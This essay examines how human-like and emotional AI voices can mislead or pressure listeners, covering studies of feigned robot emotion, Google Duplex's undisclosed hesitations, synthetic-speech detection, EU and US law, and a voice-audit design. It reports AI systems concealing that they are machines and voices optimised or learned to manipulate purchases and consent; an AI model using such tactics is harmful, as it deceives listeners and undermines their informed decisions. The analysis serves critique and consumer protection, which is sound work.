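An insurer's AI assistant can say "Your claim has been refused" in a soft, sorry voice. The words don't mention a feeling, so any suggestion that the assistant has one comes from the tone.

One view is that the tone is good manners and doesn't imply any feeling. Flight attendants welcome every passenger warmly, and nobody concludes that they are fond of them all. A cheerful refusal, on this view, would be rude. The opposite view is that listeners hear a sorry voice as a sign that someone is sorry, just as they hear a falling pitch as a sign that someone is sure. Researchers call this dispute the "deception objection". Some argue that displays of emotion with no feeling behind them leave people open to manipulation and could dull their responses to real emotion. Others reply that the displays aren't deceptive if they suit the context and the design gives people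 an accurate idea of what the machine can do.

*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024) reports a survey of 498 people on three kinds of robot deception proposed by John Danaher, who writes about the ethics of technology. Each person read one story and rated how deceptive the robot was, from 0 to 100, and how much they approved or disapproved of what it did, from −100 to +100.

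| Kind of deception | Story | Deceptiveness | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| External state: misrepresents the outside world | A robot lies to an elderly woman about her dead husband to spare her feelings | 62.4 | +22.7 |
| Superficial state: suggests an ability or feeling the robot lacks | A robot expresses pain while helping a colleague move something heavy | 60.4 | −39.3 |
| Hidden state: conceals an ability or state the robot has | A housekeeping robot secretly records people in a rented home | 78.3 | −74.6 |

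People found the feigned pain about as deceptive as an outright lie and approved of it much less. This counts against the idea that everyone treats a machine's emotions as a harmless convention. But nobody in the study heard a voice, and pain is an unusual test because people aren't used to machines complaining that furniture is heavy, whereas they already know the custom of using a soft voice for bad news. Asking participants whether the behavior was deceptive may also have led them to see it that way.

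The charity experiments with a trembling voice give more direct evidence on whether listeners take an AI's emotional voice as a sign of real feeling. Listeners felt more concern for the AI when its voice trembled, and they probably wouldn't have if they had heard the tremble as politeness. But people also feel concern for film characters without believing that anyone is in danger, so the listeners' concern may not mean they believed the AI had feelings.

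The feeling itself may matter less than what listeners infer from it. If a medication reminder sounds worried, a patient living alone could conclude that a nurse is monitoring her and would notice if she fell ill. That belief is false and could be dangerous, whether or not she thinks machines have emotions. If she only thinks the voice is nice, it does little harm. *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek, 2024) lists false personalised care among the faults of interfaces that act socially, along with playing on emotions and being passive-aggressive.

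### Hesitations, laughter and breaths

In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented Duplex, a system that phoned a hair salon and booked an appointment. It said "umm" and "ahh", and the receptionist had no warning that the caller was a machine. *Is Google Duplex Too Human?* (O'Neal, 2018) describes how the presentation delighted many in the audience but alarmed ethicists, who thought Google had used the hesitations to deceive her. Within days Google said that Duplex would identify itself, according to a news report listed in *Mirages* (2023), a paper on human-like dialogue systems.

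O'Neal surveyed 405 people who heard the same kind of call made by an actor, by Duplex and by the ordinary Google Assistant. They had difficulty telling Duplex from the actor. They didn't find Duplex eerie, and they preferred the actor's voice only narrowly.

An "um" can keep the speaker's turn, suggest that the next words are hard to find and make the speaker sound human, all at once. If Duplex said "um" while it was working out a reply to something unexpected, the sound was an honest sign of delay, but it would not be if the software had already composed the sentence. A summary of *Mirages* in InterMedia notes that hesitations also affect how confident people think a system is, so a company that adds them at random to sound natural is also sending false signals about which answers are doubtful.

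Breaths and laughs are harder to defend as information about the machine. Software doesn't need air, although a breath can help listeners hear where a phrase begins. Laughter suggests amusement, and in Block's Dessa it comes with sighs, giggles and stumbles.

People at Google decided that Duplex should hesitate, while Dessa's system learned its speech habits from recordings. If a company knows that callers will take its product for a person, it is no excuse that nobody scripted how the voice speaks. The same applies to a sales voice that software finds by trial and error.

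Croucher argues that the old robotic voice was a safety feature, because people who heard it knew at once that nobody was there. He reports that the FBI still advises people to listen for tone and word choice to spot a cloned voice, a check that models like Dessa could defeat. The bureau also suggests that families agree on a secret word, which doesn't depend on anyone recognizing a fake by ear.

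### Detection and disclosure

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, tested whether the circumstances in which people hear a voice affect how well they spot synthetic speech. They gave 47 Americans 20 clips: five were real, five were fully synthetic and ten mixed real and synthetic speech. The participants marked any parts that sounded artificial. Half believed they were evaluating a promising new technology, and the other half that they were protecting a platform from an attacker. All participants saw a pleasant or unpleasant picture before each clip. About half the clips, chosen at random, were labelled as coming from a verified source.

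None of this had a reliable overall effect on detection. People marked 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech as synthetic, compared with 29.3% of the synthetic parts of mixed clips and 3.6% of the real clips. They spent about half a minute less on clips with the reassuring label, but were no worse at spotting the synthetic parts.

The 8.3% figure understates how much listeners noticed. They could place only one flag on a clip they suspected, and it covered about half a second of a recording that lasted more than ten seconds. As a group, they classified all five fully synthetic clips as partly synthetic, and they rated synthetic speech more than a point lower for quality on a 5-point scale. Erscoi and Kinnunen suggest that a caller could persuade people to comply even when they sense that something is wrong.

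Listeners' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have correctly identified a voice as real or synthetic. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, people classified only 37.5% of voices correctly, worse than guessing, but almost half said they were "very confident" about at least five of their decisions. The 172 people in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* were equally confident about real and synthetic voices. Detection rates vary a lot with the voices and the task (people did much better in the phishing survey), so no single percentage describes how well people detect synthetic voices.

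The label in Erscoi and Kinnunen's experiment vouched for the audio, so the results can't show how listeners would respond to an honest "this is an AI". Fan and Liu's Mandarin experiment is more relevant. People responded less to the same clips when they believed an AI was speaking, so disclosure can weaken a voice's influence. The effect may be smaller in real life, because Fan and Liu compared an AI label with a human one, while an actual disclosure would be added where there would otherwise be no label, and many callers already suspect they are talking to an AI.

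Telling listeners that a voice is artificial also leaves much of its influence intact. Park and colleagues' voicebot sold more shipping upgrades than a person who read the same script. A caller who knows the pharmacy's assistant is a machine still can't tell which of its answers to check.

### Dishonest anthropomorphism and the replies to it

Leong and Selinger's *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019) groups these complaints under the term "dishonest anthropomorphism", meaning human-like design that leads people to wrong beliefs about what a machine is, feels or does. The paper classifies the types of dishonest anthropomorphism and their harms, building on an earlier principle of "honest anthropomorphism" from research on robots and privacy. According to *Block that metaphor* (2018), a column about a draft of the paper, the aim was to help designers of household robots protect people's privacy.

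An assistant that answers a whisper with a whisper makes a conversation feel confidential, even if the company is recording it. When it is, the human-like whisper helps hide the recording, which is the kind of concealment that people in the robot study disliked most. A cheerful weather forecast also sounds human, but it hides nothing the listener needs to know.

Dula, Rosero and Phillips (2023), in *Identifying Dark Patterns in Social Robot Behavior*, are more concerned about attachment. They argue that people can form emotional bonds with a robot that has no bond with them, and that companies could use this to exploit children and elderly people in particular. They are warning about a possible harm and don't measure whether it has happened. There is more evidence that human-like speech inflates expectations. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites studies in which people felt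 more emotional trust towards realistic voices, and saw fluent assistants as more intelligent and competent, which made them more likely to hand over more tasks, even though fluency doesn't make an assistant better at those tasks.

An artificial voice is less likely to deceive people who know they are talking to a machine, such as someone who bought a smart speaker and set it up. University of Melbourne's *The AI pretenders* accepts that most of us probably know Alexa isn't real, though it adds that Alexa apparently gets marriage proposals. But when Duplex phoned a receptionist, only the customer who had asked for the booking knew what was calling her. Knowing that a voice is artificial also doesn't tell anyone how reliable it is, whether a nurse is listening or what the company stores.

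The other reply is that expressive speech is easier to follow. Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, argue that human-like cues reduce the mental effort of using a system by letting people talk to it in familiar terms. This is clearly right for stress and pauses, because they show which words matter and where a phrase ends. The argument is weaker for a giggle or a sigh. Carter's random inflections also made SAM sound more human without helping anyone use its advice.

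The experts and frequent users in *Listening to the Voices* (2024) wanted enough human-likeness to make a system intuitive, but not so much that it creates false beliefs. Designers could apply this to each vocal cue separately, by asking what a listener would conclude from it and whether that conclusion would be true.

### Should machines sound like machines?

Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, propose that every talking machine use a ring modulator, an effect that made actors sound like robots in the mid-twentieth century. They want a sound that people can recognise within a second, in any language, and that doesn't limit what the system can say.

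A ring modulator multiplies the voice by a steady tone. Each frequency f in the voice turns into two, f − m and f + m, where m is the frequency of the tone. A voice with a pitch of 200 Hz has energy at 200, 400 and 600 Hz, and so on. A 30 Hz tone moves that energy to 170, 230, 370, 430, 570 and 630 Hz, and so on. The gaps between these frequencies are uneven, unlike those in an ordinary human voice, and the result sounds metallic.

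People who join a call late or hear only a short clip can still hear the effect, whereas they could miss a spoken disclosure at the start. With the effect, the salon receptionist would have known that the caller was an AI before Duplex finished its first sentence.

People may not want to listen to a robotic voice. One reader of the essay called such voices "grating", and people generally prefer human-sounding ones. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues describe a study in which a narrower pitch range and an added echo-like delay made a voice sound more machine-like and less trustworthy. However, in Torre's investment game, a generous robot did no worse with a robotic filter than with a natural voice. A mild effect might be tolerable, but someone would have to test whether people with hearing loss could still understand the speech.

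Fraudsters are a more serious problem, because they won't use the effect. Schneier and Raghavan reply that no security standard gets full compliance, and that most talking machines will run on a few large companies' services. The effect would then cover most AI calls, but the calls without it could become more dangerous. Suppose that of 100 calls, 50 come from honest people, 45 from companies' AI agents and 5 from fraudsters' AI agents, and that all of them sound human. The chance that a human-sounding call is fraudulent is 5%. If the companies adopt the effect and the fraudsters don't, that chance rises to 5 in 55, or about 9%, while people are learning to be less wary of human-sounding voices.

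The number of fraudulent calls hasn't changed in this example, and people can now recognise 45 of the 50 machines. But the scheme would need a warning that a human-sounding voice proves nothing.

The case for an artificial voice is strongest when a machine phones someone who hasn't chosen to deal with one. It is weaker for an assistant that people switch on themselves and whose voice they may prefer to pick. The effect wouldn't correct a false impression of certainty or concern in either case, because a metallic voice can still sound sure of a wrong answer. It wouldn't prevent honest signals either. When Carter and colleagues gave SAM a slightly robotic sound by layering copies of the recording at different pitches, people could still hear from its intonation which advice to doubt.

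## What laws and design safeguards require of a persuasive voice

Putting a ring modulator on every talking machine is only a proposal. Existing laws mostly concern what a company tells people, what it conceals and what harm follows, and leave the sound of the voice to the company. The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating persuasive delivery, because Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the law firm Reed Smith says formal enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

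### The AI Act's ban, element by element

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits a voice only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Someone supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people choose something they wouldn't otherwise have chosen.
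4. The choice causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain these conditions with examples. The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The Commission wants the ban read narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines.

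A neural voice agent should count as an AI system, and the ban applies to both the company that supplies it and the shop that uses it. The ban wouldn't apply if the shop hired an actor to record the same lines.

The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include words too quiet to notice, drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another, and altering people's sense of time so that they become impatient. It also mentions influence that works in ways people are unaware of, which, read literally, would cover almost every pleasant voice. Manipulative techniques, such as background audio that makes people anxious, don't have to be hidden, and people who notice them can still be victims if they can't resist them. Deceptive techniques include using a synthetic voice to impersonate a friend or relative in a scam.

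The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also points out that manipulation does not have to be intentional. A system can learn manipulative behavior from its training data or from human feedback. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. A company whose software searched for the best-selling voice would have trouble claiming this exception, because the aim of the search was to sell more.

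To show material distortion, an authority needs a plausible causal link between the technique and people's decisions, but doesn't have to wait for the effect to occur. It normally considers an average member of the group that the system targets. If the manipulation is highly personalised, it can consider a specific individual instead, which would suit a voice fitted to each customer. The European Commission says that people making an informed decision should understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their own behaviour. Few callers know how a warm voice affects their choices, and research on prosody often hasn't established this either.

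The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Under the guidelines, a companion app that copies human speech and emotional cues could fall under the ban if it makes users so dependent that serious harm, such as suicidal behaviour, becomes likely. The ban does not cover a companion app whose human-like design only keeps users more engaged.

Suppose a shop's voice assistant asks "Shall I place your order?" in a tense, hurried voice, although the offer has no deadline. In a second case, the imaginary workout app that Leschanowsky and colleagues tested asks for personal data and speeds up either "Accept" or "Decline" by 20%.

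| Element | Urgent voice at checkout | Uneven consent request |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Probably manipulative, even though customers can hear the urgency | Possibly subliminal, since many listeners would miss the change |
| Material distortion | Weak evidence: in the Mandarin study, urgency raised buying intentions slightly, but not when exaggerated | Weak evidence: one fragile result, which the researchers had not predicted |
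| Impaired informed decision | Plausible if the hurry stops people comparing prices | Doubtful if people can still hear and understand both words |
| Significant harm | Unlikely for goods that customers can return, possible for a loan | Unlikely for fitness goals, possible for a medical history |

Significant harm is the hardest element to prove in both cases. Online customers in the EU can usually cancel a purchase within 14 days, and the Commission regards short-lived, reversible harm as less significant unless it happens often. An authority could use the shop's own sales tests as evidence of distortion, but those tests could not show that wasting €5 is significant harm.

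A large total made up of small losses may not be enough either. Suppose an urgent voice gets 100,000 more customers to pay €5 for an extra they don't want. Together they lose €500,000, but each loses only €5. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but it also wants the effect on each individual to be material and significant.

With the workout app, the harm depends on the data requested. The mild request was for fitness goals and gender, the medium one for fitness goals and weight, and the intrusive one for fitness goals and medical history, which the company could share worldwide. Losing control of a medical history could be serious, but the faster word had no consistent effect on the intrusive request. The larger differences came with the medium request, where serious harm is less likely.

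If a company aims an urgent voice at older people, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act may be easier to use than Article 5(1)(a). Point (b) protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation, and it doesn't require proof that the voice appreciably impaired their ability to make an informed decision. An authority would still have to show significant harm, such as savings lost on unnecessary insurance. Loneliness doesn't count as one of these vulnerabilities, because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it can still break Article 5(1)(a).

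### Other EU rules on disclosure, selling and consent

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required AI systems to disclose that they are machines, unless this is obvious. Companies must also tell people when a system reads their emotions and label deepfakes, which can include a clone of a real person's voice. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the substance of these duties unchanged.

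Providers of generative AI must also mark its output so that software can recognise it. According to the accounting firm EY, the deadline for existing providers was 2 December 2026, so they now have to comply too. The law firm Cobalt says the Commission has published guidelines on the transparency duties and that there is a voluntary code of practice on marking. A machine-readable mark does little for someone on the phone, who can't hear it. None of these duties requires a company to disclose that it chose a voice because that voice sold more.

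In a 2024 review for Jotwell, the law professor Eyal Zamir considers what the law should do about AI that speaks to people in an undisclosed clone of their own voice. In the experiment he reviews, by Schanke, Burtch and Ray, people chose whether to keep $1.25 or send it all to a partner, who could keep the proceeds or roll a die that gave the sender a five-in-six chance of $3.50. More people sent the money when the partner's message came in a clone of their own voice. Telling them that the partner was an AI made no detectable difference.

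Zamir sees no sufficient ground for banning such voices and doubts that disclosure duties work well. He still thinks customers have a right to know that a voice copies their own, even if knowing wouldn't change their decision. That seems a reasonable minimum, but players in the experiment learned only that their partner was a machine. The harm to them is uncertain, since sending the money paid off on average if the partner was at least 43% likely to roll the die, but they never had a chance to object to the use of their voice.

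The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits an AI voice that sounds urgent at checkout better than the AI Act does, because the directive doesn't require significant harm. An authority only has to show that a practice is likely to affect the average consumer's decision. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a distorting way.

The directive's blacklist prohibits falsely stating that an offer will end very soon in order to rush a customer. A hurried tone alone is not a false statement, so an authority would probably have to challenge it under the general rules against misleading and aggressive practices. Those rules cover the overall presentation of an offer, which should include how a voice delivers it.

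The General Data Protection Regulation is better suited to challenging the uneven permission request. Where a company relies on consent to use personal data, people must give it freely and with adequate information, and the company must be able to prove that they did. No authority has to prove significant harm first. But companies can sometimes use the data on other grounds, such as needing it to fulfil a contract.

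The rules for spoken consent are also unsettled. Leschanowsky and colleagues observe that legal frameworks largely overlook deceptive patterns in voice, and that researchers haven't agreed on what a spoken consent request should include. Their own requests left out users' rights and how to withdraw consent. A more complete request would be longer and harder to remember.

### The planned Digital Fairness Act

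The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the directive on unfair practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions on it.

Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would prohibit traders from running online interfaces in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) compares this with the Digital Services Act, whose similar ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer and data protection law already cover. The new rule would extend to a shop's own voice assistant. It is less clear whether it would cover an ordinary phone line, which may not count as an online interface.

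The proposal also has a blacklist of designs, which the Commission could extend without a new law. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reports that a leaked draft lists ten. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban false claims that a product is almost sold out. An assistant that says "only two left" when there are fifty would break that rule whatever its tone. The rule would be harder to apply to an assistant that creates urgency through tone alone.

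*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) highlights two clarifications that could matter for voices. First, continuing to use a service would count as a decision that the law protects, so an authority could object to a voice that keeps people talking as well as to one that makes them buy. Second, personal circumstances, not just age or disability, could make someone vulnerable. The paper leaves open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough from AI agents.

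The proposal leaves a gap for fitted voices, though. In its impact assessment, the Commission preferred a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the article on advertising doesn't include one. If the proposal passes, it would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some cross-border infringements.

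### United States law and providers' own rules

In the United States, federal agencies have to use older, more general laws against a manipulative voice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, which it defines as those likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. In its 1980 policy on unfairness, the agency accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. It could therefore count 100,000 losses of $5 together as a substantial injury, which would be difficult under the AI Act's ban.

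In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A company therefore generally needs people's consent before it calls them with one, however the voice sounds. The rule doesn't apply when customers call the company. In 2025 the Supreme Court decided that district courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of this law, so a court could disagree with the ruling.

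State bot laws mostly concern whether people know they are dealing with a machine. A California law that took effect in July 2019 made it illegal to mislead people online about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Utah's 2024 law required businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when a customer asked. A company can comply with both laws and still choose the tone of voice that sells the most.

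Enforcement can also involve a persuasive voice without depending on how it sounded. In 2024 the FCC fined the political consultant Steve Kramer $6 million over calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. The fine was for falsifying the caller ID, so the agency didn't have to show that the voice had persuaded anyone. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up to Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. Owens and colleagues had criticised Alexa for sending people to a website to cancel, but the FTC's case was mainly about what customers saw on screens.

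Voice providers also have their own rules, and the European Commission expects them to exclude prohibited uses in their contracts. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited using its services to manipulate or deceive people or to exploit their vulnerabilities. In its developer documentation, OpenAI has also instructed companies to tell listeners that its text-to-speech voices are AI-generated. ElevenLabs' rules have focused more on fraud and impersonating people without permission.

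A shop can't easily tell from such general wording whether an urgent voice at checkout is acceptable. The provider may not know either, because it can see the instruction to sound urgent but not whether the offer has a deadline.

### Safeguards and what they would cost

Letting users control the voice and its pace is the easiest safeguard to add, since most speech systems already have the settings. People who can't keep up could slow it down, and customers who distrust a charming voice could pick a plain one. But someone who phones a company once probably won't look for the settings, so the assistant would have to mention them, which would add a few seconds to every first call.

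An assistant that read competing options identically couldn't favour the flight that pays the highest commission by sounding pleased about it. The company would have to measure the pitch, pace and loudness of each reading and decide how much difference to allow, because current models adapt their delivery to the text even when the settings are the same. It should also vary the order, since going first or last may be an advantage.

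Requiring a voice to give every option equal emphasis would be a mistake when one option is riskier. A pharmacy's voice assistant should be able to stress that one of two medicines causes drowsiness. The rule could allow emphasis on a fact as long as the assistant stresses the same kind of fact equally for every option, regardless of which one earns the seller more.

Neutral delivery of consent requests is harder to define, since no voice is completely neutral. Speaking "accept" and "decline" at the same rate is a sensible precaution and has no downside, but the evidence is too thin to make it a standard. A better test of neutrality is whether listeners can say afterwards what they agreed to share, with whom and for how long.

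Sending people to a screen for the details may also cause problems, because research cited by Leschanowsky and colleagues suggests that switching between voice and screen increases mental effort and errors. They also cite evidence that spoken requests can make people feel pressured to answer. An assistant could state the main points aloud, offer to repeat them and send a written copy with a simple way to withdraw consent. This would take longer and fewer people might consent, but a company shouldn't treat losing uninformed consent as a drawback. Platforms would also have to check what their apps ask for aloud, because some apps have bypassed the formal permission system by requesting sensitive information in conversation.

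Matching the voice's confidence to its accuracy would help callers avoid relying on a wrong answer because it sounded sure, but the company would have to keep its error rates up to date. Callers would also have to learn what a doubtful tone means, as the students in Carter and colleagues' study did. They need no training to understand a warning in words, so the system should state the warning explicitly, in a tone that at least doesn't contradict it.

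A limit on optimising voices for sales would prevent more manipulation than the other safeguards, because a company could no longer find an exploitative voice by trial and error. It could choose voices by how well customers understand the offer or how often they complain, but not by purchases, consent or minutes of use. This limit would also reduce revenue the most, and some customers would lose a voice that helped them buy what they wanted. It would be hard to enforce, because software can optimise for sales indirectly through a substitute such as call length.

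A weaker limit would let companies optimise for sales but require their software to treat a sale as a failure if the customer returned the product or cancelled within 60 days. That would remove some of the reward for rushing people, but not the reward for selling subscriptions that people forget to cancel.

### How to audit a voice

The European Commission wants authorities to judge a system's effects partly from information about its impact on people's behaviour in real life. A company can produce that information with an audit that compares decisions across voices:

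1. Fix the script for the decision in question and record it in a plain voice and in the tuned one. Measure pitch, pace, loudness and pauses in both.
2. Assign each customer to a voice at random, and keep them on it if they call again.
3. Count the decisions of everyone assigned, including people who hang up.
4. Ask a sample of customers to repeat the price, or to list the data they agreed to share.
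5. After two months, compare returns, cancellations and withdrawn consents.

The company has to decide in advance how many people to include, because stopping as soon as the figures look good makes a chance result more likely. Suppose 40% of people accept with the plain voice, and the audit should detect a rise to 45%. If p1 and p2 are the two rates, the number needed for each voice is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

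The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The number of people needed in each group, n, is 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530. A more exact formula gives 1,534, so the audit needs just over 3,000 people in all, and more ambitious designs need more.

| Design | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two voices, 80% chance of detecting the rise | 1,534 | 3,068 |
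| Two voices, 90% chance | 2,053 | 4,106 |
| Five tuned voices against a plain one, corrected for five comparisons, 80% chance | 2,282 | 13,692 |
| Two voices, each with a good and a bad offer, to detect a 5-point difference in the voice's effect, 80% chance | about 3,050 | about 12,200 |

The last design is the most useful because it can detect a voice that sells the bad offer as well as the good one. A company with a million calls a month would get 12,200 callers in about nine hours, but it should spread the audit over at least a week because weekday-morning callers may differ from those who call at night.

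Outsiders can do a simpler version with recordings. Leschanowsky and colleagues paid people £9 an hour, and the median participant in their first experiment took 211 seconds. At that rate, 3,068 people would cost about £1,600 plus the recruitment platform's fees, which a regulator could easily afford. But participants would be deciding about an imaginary purchase, so access to the company's own calls would give better evidence.

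A voice may still influence listeners even if a test finds no statistically significant effect. With 1,534 people per voice, the margin of error is about plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. If acceptance rises by 3 points in the test, the true effect could range from a fall of about 0.5 points to a rise of about 6.5. The regulator should therefore set the largest rise it would tolerate, and the company should have to show that the whole range is below that limit.

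An average can also hide harm to a minority. If a tenth of callers are over 75, detecting a 5-point rise among them takes about 15,000 callers per voice, unless the auditor deliberately includes more older people.

The audit exposes some customers to a voice that may be manipulative, so the company should run the audit first on decisions that people can easily reverse. If the tuned voice gets more people to accept but fewer can repeat what they accepted, the company should withdraw the voice and ask the people who heard it to confirm their decision in writing. Companies may be reluctant to create evidence against themselves. Regulators could reduce that reluctance by treating timely auditing and correction as one of the precautions that the AI Act's guidelines encourage.
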